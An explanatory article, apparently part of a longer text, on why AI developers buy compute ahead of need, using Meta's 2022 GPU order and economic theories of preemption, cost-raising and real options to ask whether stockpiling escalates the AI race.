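# Buying AI compute ahead of need and its effect on the race between developers

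## What buying compute ahead of need means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) buy ahead, or stockpile, when they own or reserve more compute than their present and forecast uses require. Compute means the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models. At the largest scale it costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to assemble, so developers have to decide how much to buy long before they know everything they will do with it. Buying ahead matters for AI policy because one developer's purchases could push its rivals to buy more, bring powerful AI sooner and make it harder for anyone to slow down.

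### Meta's order of 2022

In the April 2024 podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive how he had known to buy AI chips in 2022, when Meta's share price was falling and investors were questioning its spending. Zuckerberg traced the purchase to Reels, Meta's short-video service. Meta had begun to recommend posts from accounts that a user did not follow, which increased the number of candidate posts for each user from thousands to hundreds of millions. Ranking that many posts required graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and Meta had too few to catch up with TikTok as fast as it wanted. Zuckerberg decided to order enough for Reels and the feeds, and then, in his words, "let's also double that". He expected a further use for the chips that Meta could not yet foresee, and guessed that it would involve training large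 models, probably for recommending content.

He had told investors a similar story two months earlier, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). He said Meta had built capacity for Reels and for "another Reels-sized AI service", called the decision "somewhat controversial" at the time, and credited it for Meta's strong supply of compute. The new need turned out to be for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In March 2024 Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, a design it was using to train its language model Llama 3.

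This is the buyer's own account, given after the bet had succeeded. Executives whose doubled orders went unused have less reason to discuss them publicly. Records from the time support parts of the account. In October 2022, Zuckerberg admitted that he had missed the AI-driven curation behind TikTok's rise (Mellor, 2022, *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend*). Later that month, Meta (2022) announced that quarterly revenue had fallen 4% and net income 52%. It also forecast capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, and attributed substantially all of the expected growth to AI capacity. Meta later lowered the forecast because a new data center design cost less to build, so the doubled order does not stand out in its total spending.

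Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023) adds a more mundane reason for the purchase. Meta had run most of its AI on ordinary processors and its own chip. It dropped a large rollout of that chip and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of GPUs from Nvidia, according to one of Reuters' sources. So some of the order was overdue replacement. None of these accounts gives the number of chips, so it remains unclear how much of the order was surplus. Language models did not use up the order right away. In February 2023, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that "basically all" of the company's AI capacity was going to ads, feeds and Reels.

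Zuckerberg told Patel that the decision "came from being behind", and he did not claim foresight. Rivalry played a part from the start, but Meta acted because a competitor's product, TikTok, had exposed Meta's own shortage of compute. He did not mention how many chips TikTok had.

### What a buyer has to order, and when

The research group Epoch AI uses "compute" in its *Methodology* to mean the capacity of the AI chips at a site. A wider sense that includes buildings and power is better suited to discussing buying ahead, because chips need both to run and each component has its own price, lifespan and waiting time.

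According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. It needs about as much electricity as a large nuclear plant produces. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and the rest goes to networking, the building, substations, cabling, land, energy and smaller items.

Epoch AI's cost model gives a rough price for holding spare compute. It converts an up-front price into a yearly cost using a capital recovery factor, which spreads the price over the asset's life and adds the cost of the money tied up in it. For a discount rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). Epoch AI estimates it at 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A billion dollars' worth of servers therefore costs about $240 million a year whether or not anyone uses them, and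 a billion dollars' worth of buildings about $130 million, so empty buildings are cheaper to keep in reserve than idle chips of the same value. The yearly cost also rises if chips go out of date faster. For the whole site, it is about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

The cheaper parts often take longest to arrive. Large power transformers took 24 to 30 months to deliver before the AI boom, and the biggest now take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. Electrical equipment may account for less than 10% of a data center's cost, yet a delay anywhere in the power chain can halt the project, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says it can take more than four years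 to go from buying land to delivering a data center. Chips come sooner, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that for the past few years the company had not really been short of chips but of "the space or the power" to put them in, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Buyers deal with these delays by signing purchase commitments, which are promises to pay for equipment, power or services that a supplier has not yet delivered. Commitments and leases show a developer's plans earlier than capex does. Capex also depends on how a company classifies its leases. Microsoft, for example, counts finance leases as capex but not operating leases. In July 2026, it lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years (Microsoft, 2026). This changed how it would classify many future leases and changed its capex forecast for the calendar year to about $175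 billion, though its investment plans were otherwise the same.

### One stock, many uses

A developer can buy compute without a use in mind because the same chips do several jobs. They train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. They run finished models for users (inference). They also run researchers' experiments and the systems that choose which ads and videos people see. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had one fleet of GPUs that did nearly all of this. Part of the case for GPUs inside Meta was that they could handle more types of model than the company's own chip, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

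Switching computing capacity to a different use costs money. Meta's new GPUs drew more power, gave off more heat and had to sit close together, and the data centers needed 24 to 32 times the networking capacity and new liquid cooling. Meta paused or canceled planned construction at four locations while it changed the design. The new buildings, like the chips, could be used for both AI and other work. Li explained on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Follow Up Call* (2023) that the company could also start a site with a smaller commitment and "flex that up" later.

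Flexibility also makes a past surplus hard to identify. By April 2024, Zuckerberg was describing Meta's GPUs as "pegged", fully occupied with training the largest Llama 3 model. He had to choose between training a smaller model for longer and starting work on the next generation. Compute that had looked excessive in 2022 was scarce two years later. Whether a developer bought ahead depends on what it expected to need when it signed, so counting its idle chips years later is a poor way to tell.

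### Four motives for the same order

Some purchases look like stockpiling but only serve forecast demand. Companies have to build capacity before customers arrive, so outsiders see the data center before they see the demand. Microsoft CFO Amy Hood told investors that the company bought GPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the length of customers' contracts. CRN reported this as a way to limit the risk of overinvesting.

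A developer may also buy compute as insurance against shortage, when it knows what it will use the compute for but doubts that suppliers will have any available at the time. Zuckerberg's wish never to repeat the Reels episode reflects this motive, at least in part. Doubling the order had more to do with keeping an option on uses that nobody can yet name. A developer can hold such an option with spare chips or spare money. In February 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that he was keeping Meta's costs down partly so that it could "surge investment" in larger training clusters if it had to.

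The remaining motive is to hold back competitors. A developer might visibly build so much capacity that a rival expects less profit from investing, which economists call preemption. Or it might buy up scarce chips or power so that the rival cannot get them. Neither Zuckerberg nor Hood gave this as a reason, but an executive who had this motive would have legal reasons not to say so. A developer's behavior is better evidence than its executives' statements, and each motive should lead to different behavior.

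| Motive | Purchases should rise when | Terms the buyer should want | Fate of spare compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving forecast demand | customers sign up and usage grows | a length that matches customers' contracts | customers soon fill it |
| Insuring against shortage | waiting times lengthen, even if demand is flat | guaranteed delivery, several suppliers | the buyer rents it out or cuts orders once supply eases |
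| Keeping an option on unforeseen uses | future uses become more uncertain | general-purpose equipment, rights to expand or cancel | the buyer holds it for new projects or rents it out for short periods |
| Discouraging or starving rivals | a rival is about to invest | binding public commitments, or exclusive supply | the buyer leaves it idle sooner than rent it to a rival |

The right to cancel is probably the most informative of these signs of a buyer's motive. A buyer who wants an option will pay for that right, but one who wants to deter a rival is better off without it, because the rival has no reason to hold back if it expects the buyer to retreat. Publicity is less informative because companies also announce large projects to attract investors and customers. SemiAnalysis has found new developers announcing multi-gigawatt sites before ordering the equipment that takes longest to arrive.

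In practice, the desire to insure against a shortage mixes with the desire to shut rivals out, and a rival who cannot get chips is in the same position whatever the buyer's motive. Motive matters more for what the buyer would accept instead. A buyer might cut back in return for assured supply if it fears a shortage, but not if it is trying to shut others out.

### What must hold for stockpiling to drive a race

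Escalation means that one developer spends more or moves faster because another has done so. Buying ahead produces escalation, and makes the resulting race harder to stop, only if four causal links hold.

Compute purchases count as ahead of need only if they exceed the need a developer foresees. The large sums being spent make this look more certain than it is. In July 2026 Hood said that demand for Microsoft's cloud services still exceeded capacity and that new capacity quickly brought in revenue. If developers are buying only for customers they already have or can reasonably predict, they may well be in a race, but stockpiling isn't driving it.

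For the buying to escalate, rivals must respond by buying more. They could instead buy less if they think the market has room for only so much capacity. Economists call two companies' choices strategic complements if more from one leads to more from the other, and strategic substitutes if it leads to less. Spending that rises everywhere at once does not show which applies, because the increases can have a common cause. For example, the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave every large technology company a reason to buy. Zuckerberg came close to describing escalation when he told Patel that Meta's product would look "lame" if someone else made good advances in reasoning, and that Meta had therefore "upped the ante and the investment". But he was worried about a rival having a better model, and did not mention a rival having more chips.

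The extra compute must also speed up AI development. Chips used to select ads, posts and videos do little for that, and this work took up nearly all of Meta's AI capacity in early 2023. As long as chipmakers cannot produce more, a larger order from one developer leaves fewer chips for the others and does not add to the total. The total grows only if the orders lead suppliers to expand.

Finally, buyers must become less willing or less able to slow down. They might become less willing because, on Epoch AI's figures, a site that a developer has spent $38 billion on costs under $1 billion a year to run, which gives the developer a strong reason to keep the machines busy. Their ability to slow down depends on contracts, and some of Microsoft's leases run for up to 20 years. Against this, Hood argued in July 2026 that roughly two thirds of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors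 and GPUs, which it could order late and buy more slowly if demand changed. That share rose to about 75% the next quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Hood was answering a question about overcapacity, not about holding back AI capabilities, and a developer that stops ordering chips still owns the ones it has installed. But a developer that paused the training of a new model could use those chips to serve customers with its existing models, so a stockpile that can be switched to other work might make some kinds of slowdown cheaper.

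## Theory: capacity built to discourage rivals

The economic theory of preemption began with established firms facing newcomers. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that a firm already in a market (the incumbent) can keep a newcomer (the entrant) out by owning so much capacity that the entrant would lose money. The incumbent need not use all of that capacity before anyone enters. Capacity deters entry partly because it is hard to undo. An entrant learns little from a low price, which the incumbent can soon raise again, but a factory is lasting. Prices in Spence's model are higher and output is lower than in earlier theories, where incumbents discouraged entry by charging less. The industry can also spend more than its output requires.

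Idle capacity deters an entrant only if the entrant expects the incumbent to use it. Dixit (1979), in a working paper that became *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), asked whether the incumbent would want to. Before building, the incumbent counts the costs of both capacity and operation in the cost of each unit of output. After building, the cost of capacity is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it, so only the operating cost affects how much it chooses to produce. This lower cost makes the incumbent willing to produce more when a rival enters. In Dixit's model, capacity deters entry only through this fall in later costs, so capacity that the incumbent would leave idle after entry has no deterrent effect.

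### A threat in numbers

In a hypothetical market that illustrates the disagreement, the price is 100 minus the total output of all firms. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 10 to run, so a unit of output costs 40. If no rival could enter, the incumbent would build 30 units, sell at a price of 70 and earn a profit of 900.

Suppose that an entrant has to pay a further 25 to set up in the market. As in Spence's model, the incumbent builds 50 units. If it ran all of them, the entrant's best option would be to add 5 units, which would sell at 45 and earn it 25. That would only just cover the entry cost, so the entrant stays away. The incumbent then runs 45 units, leaves 5 idle and earns 525, which is more than the 450 it could make by letting the entrant in.

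On Dixit's reasoning, the entrant should enter anyway, because the incumbent would not carry out its threat. With the capacity already built, each unit costs the incumbent only 10 to run, but it also lowers the price of everything else the incumbent sells. After entry, the incumbent earns most by running 40 units while the entrant runs 10. The price is then 50, and the entrant earns 100 before its entry cost of 25. Building more than 40 units therefore gains the incumbent nothing, and in this market no amount of capacity can exclude an entrant whose entry cost is below 100.

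With an entry cost of 150, preemption works. If the incumbent has *K* units and will run them all, the entrant's best size is (60 − *K*)/2, and its profit before the entry cost is the square of that number. The entrant therefore breaks even when *K* = 60 − 2√150, or about 35.5 units. It would be in the incumbent's interest to run all of these units after entry, so the threat is credible. The incumbent earns about 870, only 30 less than it would with no potential entrant.

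Deterrence costs more when demand is uncertain. Suppose the 100 in the price formula is instead 80 or 120, with equal probability. The entrant pays its 150 before it knows which, but chooses its size afterwards, so it can expand in a boom and stay small in a slump. The incumbent now needs about 46 units to keep the entrant out, and its expected profit drops to about 700. In a slump, it leaves 11 of those units idle. AI developers face much wider uncertainty than this, so deterring rivals by size alone would be expensive for them.

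### When both firms try to lead

Most of the large AI developers are already in the market, so a contest between two established firms is the more relevant case. In this case, the firms have the same costs as before but no entry cost.

| How the firms choose | Capacity of each | Total | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 20 and 20 | 40 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
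| One builds first, and the other sees it and adjusts | 30 and 15 | 45 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| One builds 30, but the other does not see it in time | 30 and 20 | 50 | 50 | 300 and 200 |
| Both build 30, each hoping to lead | 30 and 30 | 60 | 40 | 0 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 15 and 15 | 30 | 70 | 450 and 450 |

Building 30 units pays off if the rival sees it and cuts back to 15. If the rival builds 20 regardless, the firm earns only 300, compared with the 400 it would earn by building 20. If both firms build 30, the price falls to 40, which is the full cost of production, and neither makes a profit. Both still keep their machines running because the operating cost is only 10.

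Preemption eases a race when one firm visibly moves first and the other retreats, but intensifies it when both try to lead. Even when the follower retreats, total capacity rises from 40 to 45, because the leader adds 10 units to the 20 it would have built and the follower drops 5. Total capacity falls below 40 only if the leader shuts the rival out entirely, as in the market with an entry cost of 150.

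Wilson (1987) warned in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, a survey of this literature, that a model has to specify who can move first. Otherwise, either firm might preempt the other, or both might try and collide, and the model does not determine which. Two developers with similar funds and suppliers can each have good reason to think that the other will give way.

The firms' combined profit is highest if both hold back, and each then earns as much as a successful leader. But either could raise its own profit to about 506 by expanding to 22.5 units while the other stayed at 15. Wilson described how firms that build in steps might resist this temptation. Both expand to a point that each expects the other to respect, and neither goes further unless the other does. He added that it is unclear how they would settle on that point without talking. If they could choose their final capacity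 in a single irreversible step, the arrangement would fail, because neither could respond if the other cheated.

This kind of restraint depends on accurate information. In *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, Novy-Marx (2009) examined a version in which two firms share monopoly profits and each responds immediately to any expansion by the other. If each observes the other's capacity with even a tiny error, the firm that believes it is smaller builds to catch up, the other responds, and this continues until both reach the capacity they would have built if they had chosen simultaneously. In the invented market, each firm's capacity would rise from 15 units to 20.

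### Whether a rival retreats or matches

The slope of the rival's reaction function determines whether the rival builds less or more when a firm adds capacity. This function gives one firm's best choice for every choice the other might make. It slopes downward for strategic substitutes and upward for strategic complements. In the invented market, the best capacity against a rival with *q* units is (60 − *q*)/2. The slope is −1/2, so each extra unit one firm builds leads the other to build half a unit less.

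Wilson thought it fairly natural for economists to treat outputs as substitutes and, in some settings, prices as complements. He suggested that realistic models of arms races would probably treat weapons as complements, because a country wants more when its adversary has more. He traced the disagreement over excess capacity to this distinction. Several economists had assumed substitutes in predicting that firms would not build excess capacity. In some examples with complements, firms did build it to keep others out.

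Novy-Marx found that even in an ordinary product market, a leader's investment discourages a follower's only when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%. When demand is inelastic, the leader's investment makes the follower build more, and preemption is no longer profitable. The effect in AI therefore depends largely on whether lower prices greatly increase use, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

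In a contest for a single prize, a firm may respond to a rival's expansion by building either more or less. Suppose the prize is worth 1,600, capacity costs 40 a unit, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total capacity. If the rival has 2.5 units, the firm's best choice is 7.5. That rises to 10 if the rival has 10 units, falls back to 7.5 if the rival has 22.5, and reaches zero if the rival has 40. A leader therefore builds more when a laggard starts to catch up, and a firm cuts back when its rival pulls far enough ahead. Developers who see advanced AI as a prize for whoever gets there first are closer to this case than to the market for a uniform product. Whether they escalate would then depend on how close they are in capacity.

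*The Fat-Cat Effect, The Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classifies the strategic reasons for investing. It distinguishes investments that make a firm tougher, meaning that they hurt its rival's profit, from those that make it softer. To keep an entrant out, a firm should overinvest in whatever makes it tougher and underinvest in whatever makes it softer. Overinvesting here means investing more than the firm would if it ignored the effect on its rival. If the rival will compete anyway, the right choice also depends on how the rival responds to aggression.

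| Effect of the investment on its owner | Later choices are substitutes | Later choices are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher | overinvest ("top dog") | underinvest ("puppy dog") |
| Softer | underinvest ("lean and hungry") | overinvest ("fat cat") |

A fat cat might be a firm that advertises early, signs up many customers and then would rather charge them a high price than fight a newcomer for the rest. In notes on Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, Rasmusen (2001) pointed out that their advertising example depends on an unstated assumption that the incumbent has already locked up its early customers, so later advertising cannot reach them.

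Compute usually makes its owner a tougher competitor, because a developer that has already paid for its chips can serve more users at a low running cost. If developers later compete mainly on how much they can supply, a large stockpile is the better strategy under the classification. If they compete by cutting the prices of similar services, a large stockpile invites a price war, and each developer would gain by visibly holding less. An executive who expects a price war may still buy a lot of compute, but preemption is then a poor explanation for the purchase.

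### Why an incumbent may outbid an entrant

Gilbert and Newbery (1982) gave another reason for an incumbent to invest before a rival does. They studied patents, but the argument applies to any asset that an entrant needs. Suppose a monopolist earns 900, while two equal firms would earn 400 each. If the entrant needs one scarce site or license to compete, it will pay up to 400 for it. The incumbent will pay up to 500, the profit it would lose to competition, and may buy the asset and never use it. The incumbent will pay more than the entrant because competition would reduce the total profit from 900 to 800.

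Gilbert and Newbery concluded that a monopolist could win a patent race even if it was worse at research than its rivals. Salant (1982) replied in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that they had implicitly assumed nobody could transfer the patent afterwards. If owners can sell patent rights, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. In the numerical example, an entrant that held the site could sell it to the incumbent for between 400 and 500, so the prospect of resale raises what the entrant is willing to bid.

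Chips, leases and computing contracts change hands more easily than Gilbert and Newbery assumed, which favors Salant's argument. But a deal in which the incumbent pays a rival to stay out of the market may violate competition law. A grid connection at a particular site is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's case, since a rival may wait years for another.

The size of the lead needed to preempt a rival also varies between economic models. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) contrasts two kinds of patent race. If progress is certain and depends only on spending, any lead, however small, makes the rival give up. If past research has no effect on the chance of a discovery today, nobody can get ahead, and firms compete hard until one of them succeeds. AI research falls between these cases, because past work improves the chance of success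 but doesn't guarantee it. A small lead in compute is therefore unlikely to make a well-funded rival quit, though a large one might.

### Testing the conditions on compute

Preemption works only if the capacity is visible and durable, its cost can't be recovered, and the rival can still retreat. The classic possible cases in heavy industry are the aluminum producer Alcoa and the chemical company du Pont. Compute meets the conditions for preemption less well than a smelter or a chemical plant does.

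The first difficulty is that the owner of spare chips can rent them out or move them to other work, so using them to fight a rival has a cost even after they are paid for. In the market with an entry cost of 150, suppose the incumbent can rent out any unit of capacity to someone in another business. If the rent is above about 7, the incumbent will run too few of its 35.5 units after entry to keep the entrant out. At a rent of 20, it would run no more than about 27 units after entry, however many it had built. At 30, the full price of capacity, it would run 20, exactly as if it had no head start. An active rental market therefore weakens a stockpile as a threat. The threat is strongest in a slump, when few people want to rent chips, but the market is also least worth defending then.

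Chips also wear out or go out of date. Epoch AI's cost range assumes that equipment lasts three to seven years, and the demand that chips serve may change greatly in that time. This matters for preemption because the models of Spence and Dixit assume that demand is fixed and capacity lasts forever, so a leader that fills the market keeps it filled. Novy-Marx instead studied two firms that make irreversible investments while demand grows unpredictably and capital depreciates. New capacity lowers the price that all existing capacity earns, and the smaller firm loses less from this because it owns less. The smaller firm is therefore willing to build earlier, and it invests just soon enough that the larger firm gains nothing by investing first.

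In Novy-Marx's model, the outcome that is best for both firms under this strategy leaves them with the capacity they would have chosen had they moved simultaneously. Any growth in demand or any depreciation is enough to produce this result. For AI, this suggests that a large early order will not limit rivals' capacity for long. Novy-Marx did not claim that this was the only possible outcome, and he accepted that moving early can be profitable for other reasons, such as products that become more useful as more people adopt them. A developer that used its extra compute to build better models, and used those models to speed up its research, might also gain an advantage that his model leaves out.

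Extra capacity can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. Outsiders can find a large building more easily than they can count the chips inside or learn what the chips are used for. When Meta doubled its GPU order in 2022, the order did not stand out in the company's total spending, so TikTok's owner could hardly have taken it as a warning. Announcements are easier to see, but a sensible rival discounts any that are not backed by a binding contract. Secrecy is more consistent with a wish to surprise a competitor or keep plans private than with deterrence.

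Timing also makes it harder to retreat. Because power equipment takes years to arrive, two developers may both sign for large sites before either sees what the other has built. Even if one signed first, they in effect chose at the same time, which can lead to the collision in which both have 30 units. A developer that learns of its rival's order too late may have to pay cancellation fees and disappoint partners if it withdraws. A diversified company such as Microsoft can slow its chip purchases and still have a business, but a company that sells little besides frontier AI is less able to cut back, especially if its investors funded it to be a leading developer.

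On these tests, buying compute ahead is unlikely to make a strong rival retreat for long, but it could discourage a small newcomer for a few years, particularly where power is scarce. There is some risk of reading too much into these models, though. Wilson cautioned that opposing sides in a policy dispute could construct models to support nearly any prediction. He also noted that a laboratory experiment by Isaac and Smith (1985) found no predatory pricing (price cuts intended to drive a rival out) in conditions where theory suggested it should occur. These models also mostly leave out the value of waiting, which matters in games about the timing of investment.

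### Buying up what rivals need

A developer can also hurt its competitors without persuading them to retreat. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) studied firms that make their competitors' inputs, distribution or legal obligations more expensive. The competitors then produce less or charge more, and the firm gains at once, even if none of them leaves the market. In a price war, by contrast, the larger firm may lose money faster than its victim and has to hope to recover it later.

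The strategy raises the firm's profit if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. This is more likely when customers cannot easily do without the product, when competitors depend heavily on the input, and when the firm itself needs little of it. The firm does not need more money than its competitors, and it does not have to make a threat that it would rather not carry out.

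A firm can discourage rivals by buying more of a scarce input than it can use. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) gives an example in which a large firm buys an input that it does not use at all. To see how that could make sense, suppose only 30 units of the input exist, and small rivals need one for each unit they produce. Their other costs rise as they expand. At a price of p, customers buy 100 − p units, and the large firm can make the same product for 10 a unit without the input.

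If the large firm buys none of the input, the input sells for 10 and the rivals produce 30 units. The large firm also produces 30, sells them at 40 each and earns 900. If it buys 10 units of the input and stores them, the input's price doubles to 20 and the rivals can produce only 20. The large firm spends 200 on input it will never use, but it sells 10 more units of its product at a margin of 30, so its profit rises to 1,000. The rivals' combined profit falls from 450 to 200. Customers still pay 40, and the input's suppliers gain the most, as their sales double from 300 to 600.

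The result in this example depends largely on the fixed supply. If suppliers can quickly make more, the firm has to buy far more of the input to push up its price, and its rivals soon find replacements. The supply of chips, memory and power equipment is fixed for months or years at a time, but not forever. During a shortage, any chips that a hoarder leaves idle reduce the number in use. If high prices then lead suppliers to build new factories, that number may eventually be larger than it would have been without the hoarding, so the same purchase could slow AI development at first and speed it up later.

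A firm that makes part of its own supply is better placed to do this. In Salop and Scheffman's illustration, a firm that produces half of what it needs directly bears only half of a price increase, while rivals that buy everything bear all of it. The firm may then profit from buying on the open market even when it could make the same input more cheaply itself. A developer with its own AI chips has some of this advantage over one that buys every chip from Nvidia. The advantage shrinks if its own chips need the same scarce memory and factory capacity as everyone else's.

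Salop and Scheffman's 1983 paper also listed research races and advertising among the ways to raise rivals' costs. Their example was an efficient advertiser that increases its spending, knowing that less efficient competitors will have to match it. The increase can be profitable even if the advertising brings in no new customers. A developer with unusually cheap compute could do the same by training ever larger models. Its rivals would have to spend more to keep up, and the developer would profit from the difference in cost. Because this strategy depends on rivals matching the developer, it would escalate the race even if it weakened them.

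It is hard to tell whether a firm is hoarding an input to hurt rivals or buying extra as a precaution. Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, distinguished overbuying that raises rivals' costs from predatory overbuying, which drives competing buyers out of the input market so that the survivor can later pay suppliers less. For either kind, a court would have to decide how much buying is too much. Salop and Scheffman (1986) offered a demanding test, which compares the price a firm pays for the last unit of an input with the value of the output that unit adds. A firm that knowingly pays more than the unit is worth in production is probably buying it for its effect on rivals.

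Compute may prove valuable for a use nobody had thought of when it was bought. Zuckerberg's doubled order might have seemed more than Meta could use in 2022 and easily justified by the company's own needs two years later. Idle chips alone are therefore weak evidence that a developer bought compute to keep it from rivals. Paying a supplier not to serve a competitor would be stronger evidence. Reservations of memory chips deserve the same scrutiny, since several developers depend on a few manufacturers.

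Salop and Scheffman acknowledged that their 1986 models left out rivals' countermeasures. The obvious countermeasure for a developer that fears losing access to chips is to sign its own contracts early and for more than it expects to need. It has reason to do this whatever the first buyer's motive. Its order then worsens the shortage for everyone still waiting, which gives them the same reason to buy ahead.

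## Theory: capacity bought to keep options open

A developer can have good reason to buy more compute than it needs even if it has no rival to hold back. It does not know what it will want to run in three years. It may regret buying now, but if it waits, it may pay more or go without. Economists study such choices as real options, by analogy with financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. The best-known result favors waiting, but the same reasoning can favor buying early, and rivals' purchases can push a developer either way.

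### The value of waiting

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government deciding whether to build a canal through the Everglades, a national park in Florida. The canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but the government can still build it later if it waits. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. A company that cannot recover what it spends on a plant is in the same position. Waiting lets the company invest later if prospects improve and avoid a loss if they get worse, but the company gives up the profit it could have earned in the meantime.

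To work out the margin, McDonald and Siegel assumed that the value of the finished project, *V*, moves up and down at random by percentages of its current level, while the cost, *I*, stays fixed. The firm chooses a trigger value, *V\**, and invests the first time *V* reaches it, for a gain of *V\** − *I*. The firm may have to wait a long time for this gain, or may never get it, so today the gain is worth only a fraction (*V*/*V\**)^β of its full amount. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, but later and with less certainty. The trigger that makes (*V\** − *I*)(*V*/*V\**)^β as large as possible satisfies

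*V\**/*I* = β/(β − 1)

The exponent β depends on the interest rate *r*, the volatility σ (the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in *V*) and the cost of delay δ, which is the yearly return a firm gives up by not yet owning the project, as a share of its value:

β = 1/2 − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √[((*r* − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2*r*/σ²]

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion. The last column below shows how much such a site would have to be worth before a developer should build it.

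| Interest rate | Cost of delay | Volatility | β | Required ratio of value to cost | Required value of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 2.16 | 1.86 | $71 billion |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 1.44 | 3.30 | $125 billion |
| 5% | 30% | 40% | 4.27 | 1.31 | $50 billion |

More uncertainty raises the value required to justify investing now, because the firm learns more by waiting, while a higher cost of delay lowers it. AI developers face high uncertainty and a high cost of delay. Nobody knows what a gigawatt of compute will earn in five years, but a developer that releases a model a year late may lose its customers to competitors. Whether a developer should wait under this theory therefore depends heavily on the cost of delay, which is hard to measure from outside.

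McDonald and Siegel calculated that, for reasonable figures, a firm should wait to invest until a project is worth twice its cost. In one of their cases, the interest rate is 2%, volatility is about 14% and the firm expects no growth in the project's value. If that value equals the cost, investing today gains the firm nothing, but the option to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. The journal version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reached the same threshold of twice the cost, assuming that well-diversified, risk-averse investors set the option's value.

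A rival's breakthrough could also destroy the opportunity while the firm waits. McDonald and Siegel let the project's value fall to zero at a random date and showed that a higher risk of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the second row of the table, adding a risk of about one in four a year lowers the required ratio from 3.30 to 1.67. A lower ratio does not always lead to more investment, because the same risk may also reduce the value of the finished project.

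### Buying more later, and selling what is left over

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes between two options a firm may have. The option to expand later reduces its incentive to invest now, while the option to sell later increases it. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) explains that waiting is valuable because the firm can expand later. A firm that could never buy again would have no reason to wait, so it would invest today if the project was worth more than it cost. Irreversibility, which people often give as the reason waiting is valuable, matters because it removes the option to sell, which would otherwise encourage the firm to buy.

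A shortage of compute can cancel the usual advice to wait before buying. Dixit and Pindyck modeled a firm that faces a rising purchase price for equipment and a falling resale price. They attributed the rise to other firms' expansion and the fall to better products from others. In one case, a unit of equipment costs 3 to buy and resells for 1. If both prices hold steady, the firm should expand only when an index of demand reaches about 6.6. If it expects the purchase price to rise 20% a year, it should expand at 3.1. A resale price that falls 20% a year raises the threshold only from 6.6 to 6.7.

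The expected change in the purchase price can matter more than almost any other factor. For a project with no resale value, 40% volatility and a 5% cost of delay, value must be 3.30 times cost to justify buying when the purchase price is steady. That threshold drops to about 1.5 if the firm expects the price to rise 20% a year, and climbs to about 6.9 if it expects a 20% annual fall. Both expectations are plausible for compute. Each new generation of chips does more work per dollar, which is a reason to wait, but a shortage of chips or power can raise prices or leave a late buyer with nothing.

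Dixit and Pindyck also found a wide range of demand over which the firm should neither buy nor sell. In the example with steady prices, the firm should expand when the index reaches 6.6 but should not sell until it falls to about 0.1. The firm would therefore keep equipment through a slump in which it would not buy any. The model exaggerates this range because it assumes that equipment costs nothing to run. Still, a data center is cheap to run once built, so a developer would probably keep using its compute long after the forecast that justified the purchase had failed.

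These rules apply to the next unit a firm might add, because the firm may already have enough capacity to make another unit unprofitable. *AI for AI* (2026), which models investment in power supply for AI data centers, finds that investment is concentrated where supply is relatively scarce and data-center demand is high, because each addition reduces what the next one can earn. A power company's existing assets can therefore be very valuable even when another plant isn't worth building. Similarly, a developer's first spare cluster can serve the most promising unforeseen use, but a fifth is useful only if four more uses appear.

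### When buying early is the option

Sometimes a firm has to invest now to be able to pursue an opportunity later. Economists call this kind of investment a growth option. Zuckerberg's decision to double Meta's GPU order in 2022 is a good example.

The following example, which ignores interest, shows what makes such an order worthwhile. A unit of compute costs 100 now or 160 later. With probability *p*, a new use worth 300 appears. If it does not, the owner resells the unit for 60.

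A developer that buys now pays 100 and ends up with something worth 300 or 60, for an expected gain of 300*p* + 60(1 − *p*) − 100. If it waits, it buys only when the new use appears, and its expected gain is (300 − 160)*p*. Buying now is better if *p* is above 40%. More generally, the break-even probability is

(price now − resale price) / (later price − resale price)

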